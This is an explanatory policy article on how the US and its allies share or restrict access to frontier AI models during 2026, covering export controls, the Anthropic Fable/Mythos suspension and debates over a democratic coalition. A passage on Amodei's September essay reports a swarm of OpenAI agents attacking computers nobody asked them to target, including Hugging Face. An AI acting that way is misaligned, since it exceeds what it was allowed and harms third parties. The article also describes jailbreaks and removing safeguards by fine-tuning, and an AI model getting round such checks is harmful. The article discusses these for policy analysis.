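# Should democracies share advanced AI with their allies, with everyone, or with no one?

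## What can be shared, and with whom?

Companies in the United States and China train almost all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, and the governments of those two countries can decide who else may use them. The US government also uses export controls to influence who gets the chips that such models run on. Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad or making them available to foreigners. People in other countries, including close allies, depend on these decisions for access to the technology and sometimes for news of discoveries made with it.

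A democratic government with advanced AI has roughly three options: keep it at home, share it with other democracies, or share it with the world. The dispute over these options is hard to follow at first, partly because people use "sharing" for very different acts, such as renting computers to an ally or publishing the recipe for an antibiotic that an AI system found. A person can consistently favour one of these and oppose the other.

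### Seven things to share

Compute means the chips and data centres that companies need to train and run AI models. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. Most companies guard the weights of their best models and sell hosted access instead. Customers send requests over the internet to a model on the maker's computers, and the maker can monitor, limit or end their use. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

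Technical know-how is what engineers have learned about building these systems, such as training code and ways of preparing data. Discoveries are what people find out with a model's help. Warnings alert people to dangers, such as a weakness in their software. Money can be grants, investment or a share of profits. Passing on the gains from AI in any of these forms is usually called benefit sharing.

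| What a state or company can share | Can it shut others out? | Can it take the thing back? | What the recipient gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, though smugglers get some chips through | Rented use, yes; chips it has shipped, hardly | Power to build and to use models |
| Model weights | Yes, until it releases them openly | No | Power to use and alter the model, but not to rebuild it from scratch |
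| Hosted access | Yes, user by user | Yes, at any time | Power to use, plus some help with building |
| Technical know-how | Partly; it travels with people | No | Power to build, if the recipient has compute |
| Discoveries made with AI | Yes, until publication; after that only through patents | No | Use of the discovery, without the model |
| Warnings of danger | Yes, but usually not for long | No | A chance to protect itself, without the model |
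| Money | Yes | Only payments it has not yet made | Neither power directly; money buys both if someone will sell |

How much control a country keeps over the compute it shares depends largely on whether it exports the chips or rents out their use. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* on export controls that chips, unlike missiles, can be used remotely from another country. An owner who rents out a data centre can end the lease, but an exporter has much less control over chips that have left the country. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a common AI chip from the US firm Nvidia.) The middle estimate of 660,000 would make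 up about a third of China's compute.

Renting also lets computing power reach Chinese companies, which get roughly a fifth of their compute remotely, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. To restrict this, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese firms more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. According to ChinaTalk, it is uncertain whether the department will enforce the rule.

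Weights are the hardest thing on the list to share cautiously. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". Anyone can copy the files and pass them on. Anyone can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, and so remove its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) at small cost. Recipients cannot reproduce the model from scratch without the training code and data, which developers of open-weight models often withhold. A government could share the weights with only one ally, but keeping them secret would then depend on the security of that ally's computers.

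Hosted access gives the provider far more control. The provider may apply more safeguards to a model for some users than for others. The US developer Anthropic, for example, offered its model Mythos to selected institutions and a more limited version, Fable, to the public. This control is a drawback for the recipient, because a foreign provider can restrict, degrade or stop the service, as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns. The provider's control is also incomplete. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. A provider that detects this can close the account but can't take back the copy.

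Know-how also spreads when researchers change jobs or move. *Inside the AI Index*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, but that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Those countries therefore already have some claim to the knowledge, even where they lack the chips to apply it.

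### Four circles of recipients

The debate over who should receive advanced AI mostly concerns four groups: one state, its formal allies, the democracies, and everyone. In real cases, each group does not necessarily contain the one before it.

A state can keep advanced AI to itself and exclude even its allies. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to end all foreign access to Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Winter-Levy and colleagues report that the government later lifted the restriction.

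Formal allies are states that have promised by treaty to defend one another, and they need not be democracies. Portugal was a dictatorship under António de Oliveira Salazar when it helped found NATO in 1949.

Switzerland is a democracy that belongs to no military alliance. In January 2025, the US government sorted countries into tiers for chip exports and limited each country in the second tier to roughly 50,000 H100s' worth of advanced chips between 2025 and 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes that tier as including countries "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia". India, the world's most populous democracy, also missed the top tier. So did Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* lists among the countries whose plans depended on more compute. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later, but it is still an example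 of officials sorting countries by something other than their form of government. People also disagree about which states are democracies.

Sharing a model with everyone means sharing it with a state's rivals too, because a developer that publishes the weights can't keep them from a particular army. Meta, the US company behind the open-weight Llama models, forbade military use in its licence, but Chinese users allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to show how little a licence can enforce.

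Many actual decisions are more specific than a choice among these circles. Governments and companies often speak of a "trusted partner", meaning a state, company or agency approved for access that others do not get. The phrase means little unless the reader knows who gave the approval and for what. For example, if a developer approves a cyber-defence agency to use a model for testing hospital networks, neither the agency nor its country gains a general right to the model.

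### One drug and one software flaw

Suppose a US company runs a frontier model for a group of hospitals. In the same month, the model finds a molecule that kills a drug-resistant bacterium and a flaw in the hospitals' infusion pump software that could let an outsider change a patient's dose. The company and the government that regulates it could now share any of three things, namely the molecule's formula, a warning about the flaw, and the model itself.

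The drug's formula can be shared with everyone. Chemists in any country could make and test the molecule, and a doctor in Lagos who learns the formula takes nothing away from a doctor in Boston. Publishing the formula also reveals almost nothing about how the model works. But publication can't be undone, so a company that wants to earn money from the drug would file for a patent first.

Sharing the warning requires more care. If the company publishes the flaw at once, attackers will learn of it too, and they can exploit it until the manufacturer has written a repair and the hospitals have installed it. So the company has to tell the manufacturer first, and the government might then inform the cyber-defence agencies of its formal allies. But Swiss or Chinese hospitals may use the same pumps. Telling only the allies would be selective disclosure, which means sharing useful knowledge with only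 some of those who need it, as suits the holder. It would leave the other patients exposed even after the repair is released, because a skilled attacker who obtains the repair can often work out what flaw it fixes. Once the hospitals have had time to install the repair, there is little reason to keep the warning from anyone.

The model itself might stay with one state. A system that found a flaw in pump software can probably find flaws in power station software, and a hostile user with the weights could remove the safeguards and search for them. If the company wanted to help an ally search its own hospital networks for flaws, it could give a single agency hosted access and withdraw that access if the agency misused it.

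The division in the table is only one option. The company could instead keep the formula secret and sell the pills at a high price, while giving half the world hosted access to the model with strict safeguards. But the three decisions are separate, and an argument for one does not carry over to the others. The risk that attackers would misuse the weights is a reason to guard the weights, but not to withhold an antibiotic.

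### Who holds what today

Epoch AI estimated from customs records in October 2026 that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Older estimates are still cited. Abecassis and colleagues, using Epoch's database of large computing clusters, give the United States about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

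The newer estimate is probably more reliable, because the database covers only a fraction of the world's chips. The figures that Abecassis and colleagues take from it for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million. China discloses little about its computing centres, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds. These gaps don't cast doubt on the American lead, but they do make the exact ratio unreliable.

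Most of this compute belongs to companies. By Epoch AI's count, the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not settle who uses it, because these companies have customers in many countries. The United States has the most compute but relies on factories abroad for most of the chips, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

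The same two countries dominate model-building. Developers in the United States released 50 notable models in 2025, those in China 30 and those in South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the count makes the field look more open than it is. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train such models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch's data up to August 2026. The two countries' models were closer in quality than one would expect from their chips. Stanford HAI put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

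AI use is distributed differently across countries. EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI tool, one that produces text or images on request, in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% the quarter before. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. Ireland came third with 49.9%, just ahead of France and Norway, according to Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

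A country can use AI heavily without building the most advanced systems. The United Arab Emirates is not a democracy, and it is a middle power, meaning a state with economic or diplomatic weight that does not lead in frontier AI. Its residents have still benefited from access to models hosted by foreign providers, though that access lasts only as long as the providers allow it.

These adoption figures are less precise than their decimals suggest. Microsoft starts from anonymised data on the use of its own platforms and corrects for factors such as internet coverage and device market shares. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* explains that the method leaves out some newer AI services, and that Microsoft expects China's figure in particular to rise when it adds them. Coverage of Russia and Iran is also limited, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age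 adults who use generative AI* (2026). The figures also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day.

Even with those limits, the gap between rich and poor countries is plain. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used these tools, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 28.8% and 16.2%. The gap grew from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, although the ratio hardly changed. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* links low adoption to a lack of electricity and internet access, low incomes, and languages with little digital text; adoption is lower in Malawi and Laos even after adjusting for income and internet access. Nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. In principle, they could download an open-weight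 model for free, but they would first need power, a connection and a computer, whereas a new drug could reach them without any of these.

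## How have allies gained and lost access since April 2026?

In April 2026, American AI companies decided which foreigners could use their best models. By mid-July, the White House was reportedly approving their access lists, and in August it finished rules for early access but did not publish them. Most of these changes began with one model's ability to find software flaws.

### A model for defenders only

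On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unfixed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could also use the model to find flaws, and Anthropic said it still had to develop safeguards to prevent that. It therefore gave selected defenders hosted access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before other developers built equally capable models.

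The eleven organisations that joined Anthropic at the launch were all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use. People abroad without access still benefited, because software such as Linux runs on computers everywhere and anyone can install the repairs. But a Spanish power company outside the programme could not use the model to search its own code.

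On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, choosing those whose software matters most. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times got a list of fourteen of the countries from one unnamed person, and TechCrunch repeated it in *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The list includes formal allies such as Japan, Germany and France, but also India and Switzerland.

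After the announcement, each of these organisations still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Two weeks later, no European bank had the model and the European Union was still asking for it, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

Also on 2 June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI that lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before release, so that officials can check it for dangerous cyber abilities. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licence. Allies still had some reason for concern, because a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and the US government sees them before any other trusted partner does, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*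 points out.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards in Mythos 5 and gave it to a smaller group. Neither is the April model, although some accounts confuse them. An article on Mondaq, for example, says Anthropic released Mythos 5 in April.

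| Model | Announced | Who could use it | Did the directive name it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Members of Project Glasswing | No |
| Fable 5 | June | The public, with safeguards | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | June | A limited group, with some safeguards lifted | Yes |

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq.

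Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It said its other models would stay available, which apparently included Mythos Preview.

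David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly made the administration's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He also said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

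Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if the government held every developer to this standard. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set in law and based on technical facts.

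Outsiders who have not seen the demonstration can't settle this dispute, but some of Anthropic's own statements support the officials' worry. Ten days before the directive, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week after that, it released Fable 5. In its June statement, it also conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

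Other facts favour the company. Anthropic says its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber skills, which suggests that those skills may not have been the whole problem. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic after a dispute over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials could still be right about a flaw in the product even if they held a grudge against the company.

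### Why the order covered employees and allies

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. But Rozenshtein calls this letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

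The order covered Anthropic's staff because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule exempts lawful permanent residents but would cover a Canadian engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa. It fits fairly well for engineers who handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could also lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

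Commerce's decision to treat Canada like China is harder to explain. The department cited a section of the export rules about military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this choice odd because the order covered every "foreign person". That category includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated abroad, so it covers a German hospital as well as a Russian spy agency.

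Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern. One possible security concern is that an attacker could open an account in Toronto as easily as in Shanghai. Commerce also had no ready-made set of rules for different countries, because the administration had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights on the control list.

The legal case for restricting access is weaker for ordinary users, who never receive the weights, than for engineers. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. It could argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release, but Harvard Law Review doubts this argument. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert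 can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein is more generous and calls the legal authority plausible. Some individual replies, such as those that help a hostile state attack a network, might count as controlled technology. But he argues that to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

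Customers abroad lost access to the new models for 18 days. American customers lost them too, and Anthropic's older models still worked, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced sudden interruptions. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, saying that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly hurt its business.

The more serious loss was confidence. RUSI observes that allied users had learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. The French law professor Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, whether the government had a legitimate security concern or overreacted. The evidence fits his reading, since an administration targeting Europe is unlikely to have chosen a measure that also cut off Americans. But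 a European hospital or bank that relies on a US model still has to plan for being cut off, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Evian and the return of the models

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the directive. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, delegates asked Lutnick and other US officials about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Rose and colleagues reported this for Reuters, citing three unnamed diplomatic sources, after the Financial Times first reported it.

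One of the diplomats said the partners might be countries or companies. If Washington approved companies, a French bank might get a model that the French cyber-defence agency could not use, whereas approving countries would presumably give the French government a say in who used the model.

Nothing firm came of the talks. European leaders also met Trump and the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the directive. The White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess how serious a model's flaws are, and Trump said he no longer considered the company a national security threat.

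On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company's work with officials had "yielded significant progress". Mythos came back before Fable, even though Mythos has fewer safeguards. This order makes sense because officials could check a short list of Mythos users, while Fable was open to the public.

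OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day, and again most of the world had to wait. The company had planned an open launch but began with a limited preview at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the preview included about 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* uses milder wording, saying that the company had "shared" the participants with the government. The two accounts differ on whether the government or OpenAI had the final say over who got access, which is what matters to foreign users.

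OpenAI gave its own safety reason for releasing the model in stages. In tests, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack without help, so it stayed below the company's highest cyber risk level. OpenAI said such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model. But it objected to government-controlled access as a lasting arrangement, because this keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners".

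Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a company can hardly refuse a request two weeks after seeing a competitor shut down. The inference is fair, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without the threat. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, so its delay was shorter than Fable's. Even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race.

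Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, Mondaq reports. It could use that information to obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. American customers, the people Washington is most likely to listen to, would then have much less reason to complain alongside allies.

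Foreign governments responded by asking to be included. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. In the meantime, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted "trusted partners" to help shape the controls instead of having rules imposed on them. Axios noted that the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains, only the week before, but joining did not give them automatic access to the models.

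### The White House list and the unpublished framework

Until July, Anthropic decided who joined Glasswing, and OpenAI decided who joined its similar programme, Daybreak. On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House was now deciding which organisations got access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that CNBC relied on two unnamed sources and that the White House called participation voluntary. If the sources are right, a foreign hospital that wants early access to a model has to satisfy the US government as well as the developer.

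The June order set a deadline of 1 August for a framework on testing new models. An official said the framework was ready, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for it to be published. By then the large developers had read it, but the administration had largely left out open-source developers, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

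There may be good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. Publishing the exact tests would help developers train their models to pass them, and publishing a precise threshold for dangerous cyber skills might reveal what worries American intelligence agencies. But these reasons don't obviously apply to the rules for choosing partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that even American companies were unsure how these rules worked.

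Governments can also do this more openly. RUSI contrasts the US approach with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out when European officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it.

Britain lost a different kind of access, to new models before their release. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. The Trump administration later asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute such access, then reversed this decision, according to Reuters (2026) on 12 October. Reuters was relaying a report from a single newspaper, the Telegraph, and gave no date or reason for the original request. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond.

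If the report is right, the request took away Britain's chance to look for dangerous abilities in a model before its release. Testers could still find them afterward, but attackers might find them first. American developers would also have lost an experienced tester. The reported reversal lets companies share models with the institute again, though there is no sign in the report that they must.

### What allies can count on in December 2026

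No written scheme for allied access is publicly known. The Evian talks ended without one, and the US framework could contain one, but outsiders can't tell. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. There are also no published rules on whom an allied government should ask for access, whether approval for one model carries over to the next, or how to contest a refusal.

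Allies do have some practical routes to the models. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme that security teams can apply to join. It has three levels of access, and Anthropic said that Glasswing's existing members would move into one of them. The programme includes Mythos 5.1, a newer version of the model that Commerce restricted in June. Anthropic mentions neither nationality nor government approval in its short notice, so it is hard to tell how the programme fits with the White House's reported control over the lists.

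The administration's latest published steps concern AI developers. On 3 December its AI task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the milestones the White House announced covers access for allies.

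## What is the case for keeping advanced AI among democracies?

One of the fullest public cases for limiting who gets advanced AI comes from Anthropic, the company that the June order hit, and especially from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the limits he favors differ from the Commerce Department's. He wants democracies to share AI with one another and keep it from authoritarian rivals.

Some people want to keep advanced AI among democracies so that they stay ahead of rival states, and some want to prevent misuse by anyone. People often make both arguments at once, but the two lead to different restrictions, and the argument about misuse has little to do with democracy.

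### Staying ahead

Amodei set out his plan in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in a passage that the physicist Max Tegmark quotes at length in a critical reply, *The Hopium Wars*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build more powerful models quickly, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support the coalition (the carrot). Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually prefer the benefits to the contest. This is the entente strategy, and it depends on five premises:

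1. Powerful AI will give its holder a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. Someone will build it, whatever the democracies do.
3. Democracies would use it better than authoritarian states.
4. Democracies can keep their lead by restricting what rivals get.
5. From that position, they can share the benefits with others.

On the first premise, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses. Ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones, and so on. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds that advanced models would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would become a lead in those fields too.

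Critics doubt that a better model translates so directly into power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics. A country with a better drone design, for example, still needs factories to build the drones. Anthropic concedes part of this, warning in its paper that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. It also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won. The first premise is therefore plausible for a lead of several years but much less certain for a small one.

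The second premise is easier to accept, since Chinese companies already build models close to the American ones. Even Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But this only rules out the United States stopping alone. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party.

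In support of the third premise, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and arrest others, and that AI could do much of that work. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies use facial recognition and biometric data against ethnic minorities, and to China's export of such technology to other autocrats.

Amodei recognises that the same thing could happen in a democracy. He writes that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and he wants a ban on using such weapons inside the United States. If he is right, a country needs legal limits on its own government's use of powerful AI, as well as elections, to hold the technology safely. The magazine Current Affairs goes further and calls the division into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic.

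Under the June essay's proposal, members of the coalition would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI and align their drug approvals so that new medicines reach patients sooner. Countries less like the founders could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, every leading AI developer is based in the United States, so a Japanese or German company with all the access it wanted might still lose it overnight, as foreign users of Fable did in June.

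### From scaling quickly to slowing down

In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale up quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

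Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Then companies in democracies, with help from their governments, would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make the systems safer.

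Amodei's condition for a slowdown is that it must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

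In 2024, democracies' lead in advanced AI was mostly a source of military strength and bargaining power. Now it also gives them time, because a country that is a year ahead can use some of that year for testing without falling behind.

The third step needs China's cooperation, and the first reactions were not promising. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who complained of "fearmongering" and a state newspaper that called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States also denied China the chips it needs.

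Supporters of the entente answer that strength makes agreement more likely. The blog Noahpinion argues that China would be much likelier to cooperate on safety if American models were comfortably ahead, and Anthropic makes the same claim. This may be right, but neither gives much evidence for it. Later in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, while the export controls stayed in place. The two governments could evidently take those steps without a commanding American lead, but a verified limit on the pace of AI development would require far more of both.

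### Misuse by anyone

The second argument is that the model itself can be dangerous. If it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, each new person or organisation that has it might use it that way, or lose it to someone who would.

The risk of disaster grows with the number of organisations that hold a model's weights. As an invented example, suppose each holder has a 1% chance per year of causing or allowing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 5% with five holders and about 39% with 50. In reality, some holders are riskier than others, and a ransomware gang poses more danger than Norway's cyber-defence agency. But the least secure holder matters most, because one leak can make the weights available to everyone.

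The evidence from 2026 is better for cyberattacks than for weapons. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Sol both found real flaws in widely used software. On biological weapons, Amodei wrote in June only that he believed the risks "may soon follow".

Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the results differ greatly between companies. Anthropic's 2028 paper cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. When testers used a common jailbreak, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The paper also cites an independent assessment of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did. These tests measured how often models comply,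 and a model that answers a question about weapons does not necessarily give useful help. However, companies often release such models with open weights, which lets users remove any safeguards.

Safeguards can hold up reasonably well when the developer keeps control of the model. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards largely withstood attacks by Britain's AI Security Institute and other testers. The jailbreak that worried US officials was discovered only after the release, so such testing does not guarantee that a model with safeguards is safe. But even imperfect safeguards give a developer options that fall between selling a model to everyone without limits and withholding it from everyone.

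Vetted access has already benefited many people outside the vetted group. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Everyone who updates Firefox gets those fixes, including people in China.

This works less well for biology. Amodei writes in a footnote to the June essay that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Nobody can patch the human immune system overnight the way a browser maker can patch a browser. A developer might reasonably lift a model's cyber safeguards for many vetted security teams but lift its biological safeguards for almost nobody.

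The misuse argument does not depend on the user's form of government. A criminal in Denmark can misuse a model as easily as one in Belarus, and a careless laboratory in a democracy can lose the model's weights. The argument gives democracies a good reason to guard the weights and vet their users. It does not support sending the weights to allies, though democracies might want to do so to build a strong coalition, and it does not justify refusing a guarded version to a hospital in a country outside the coalition.

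### What if nobody can control it?

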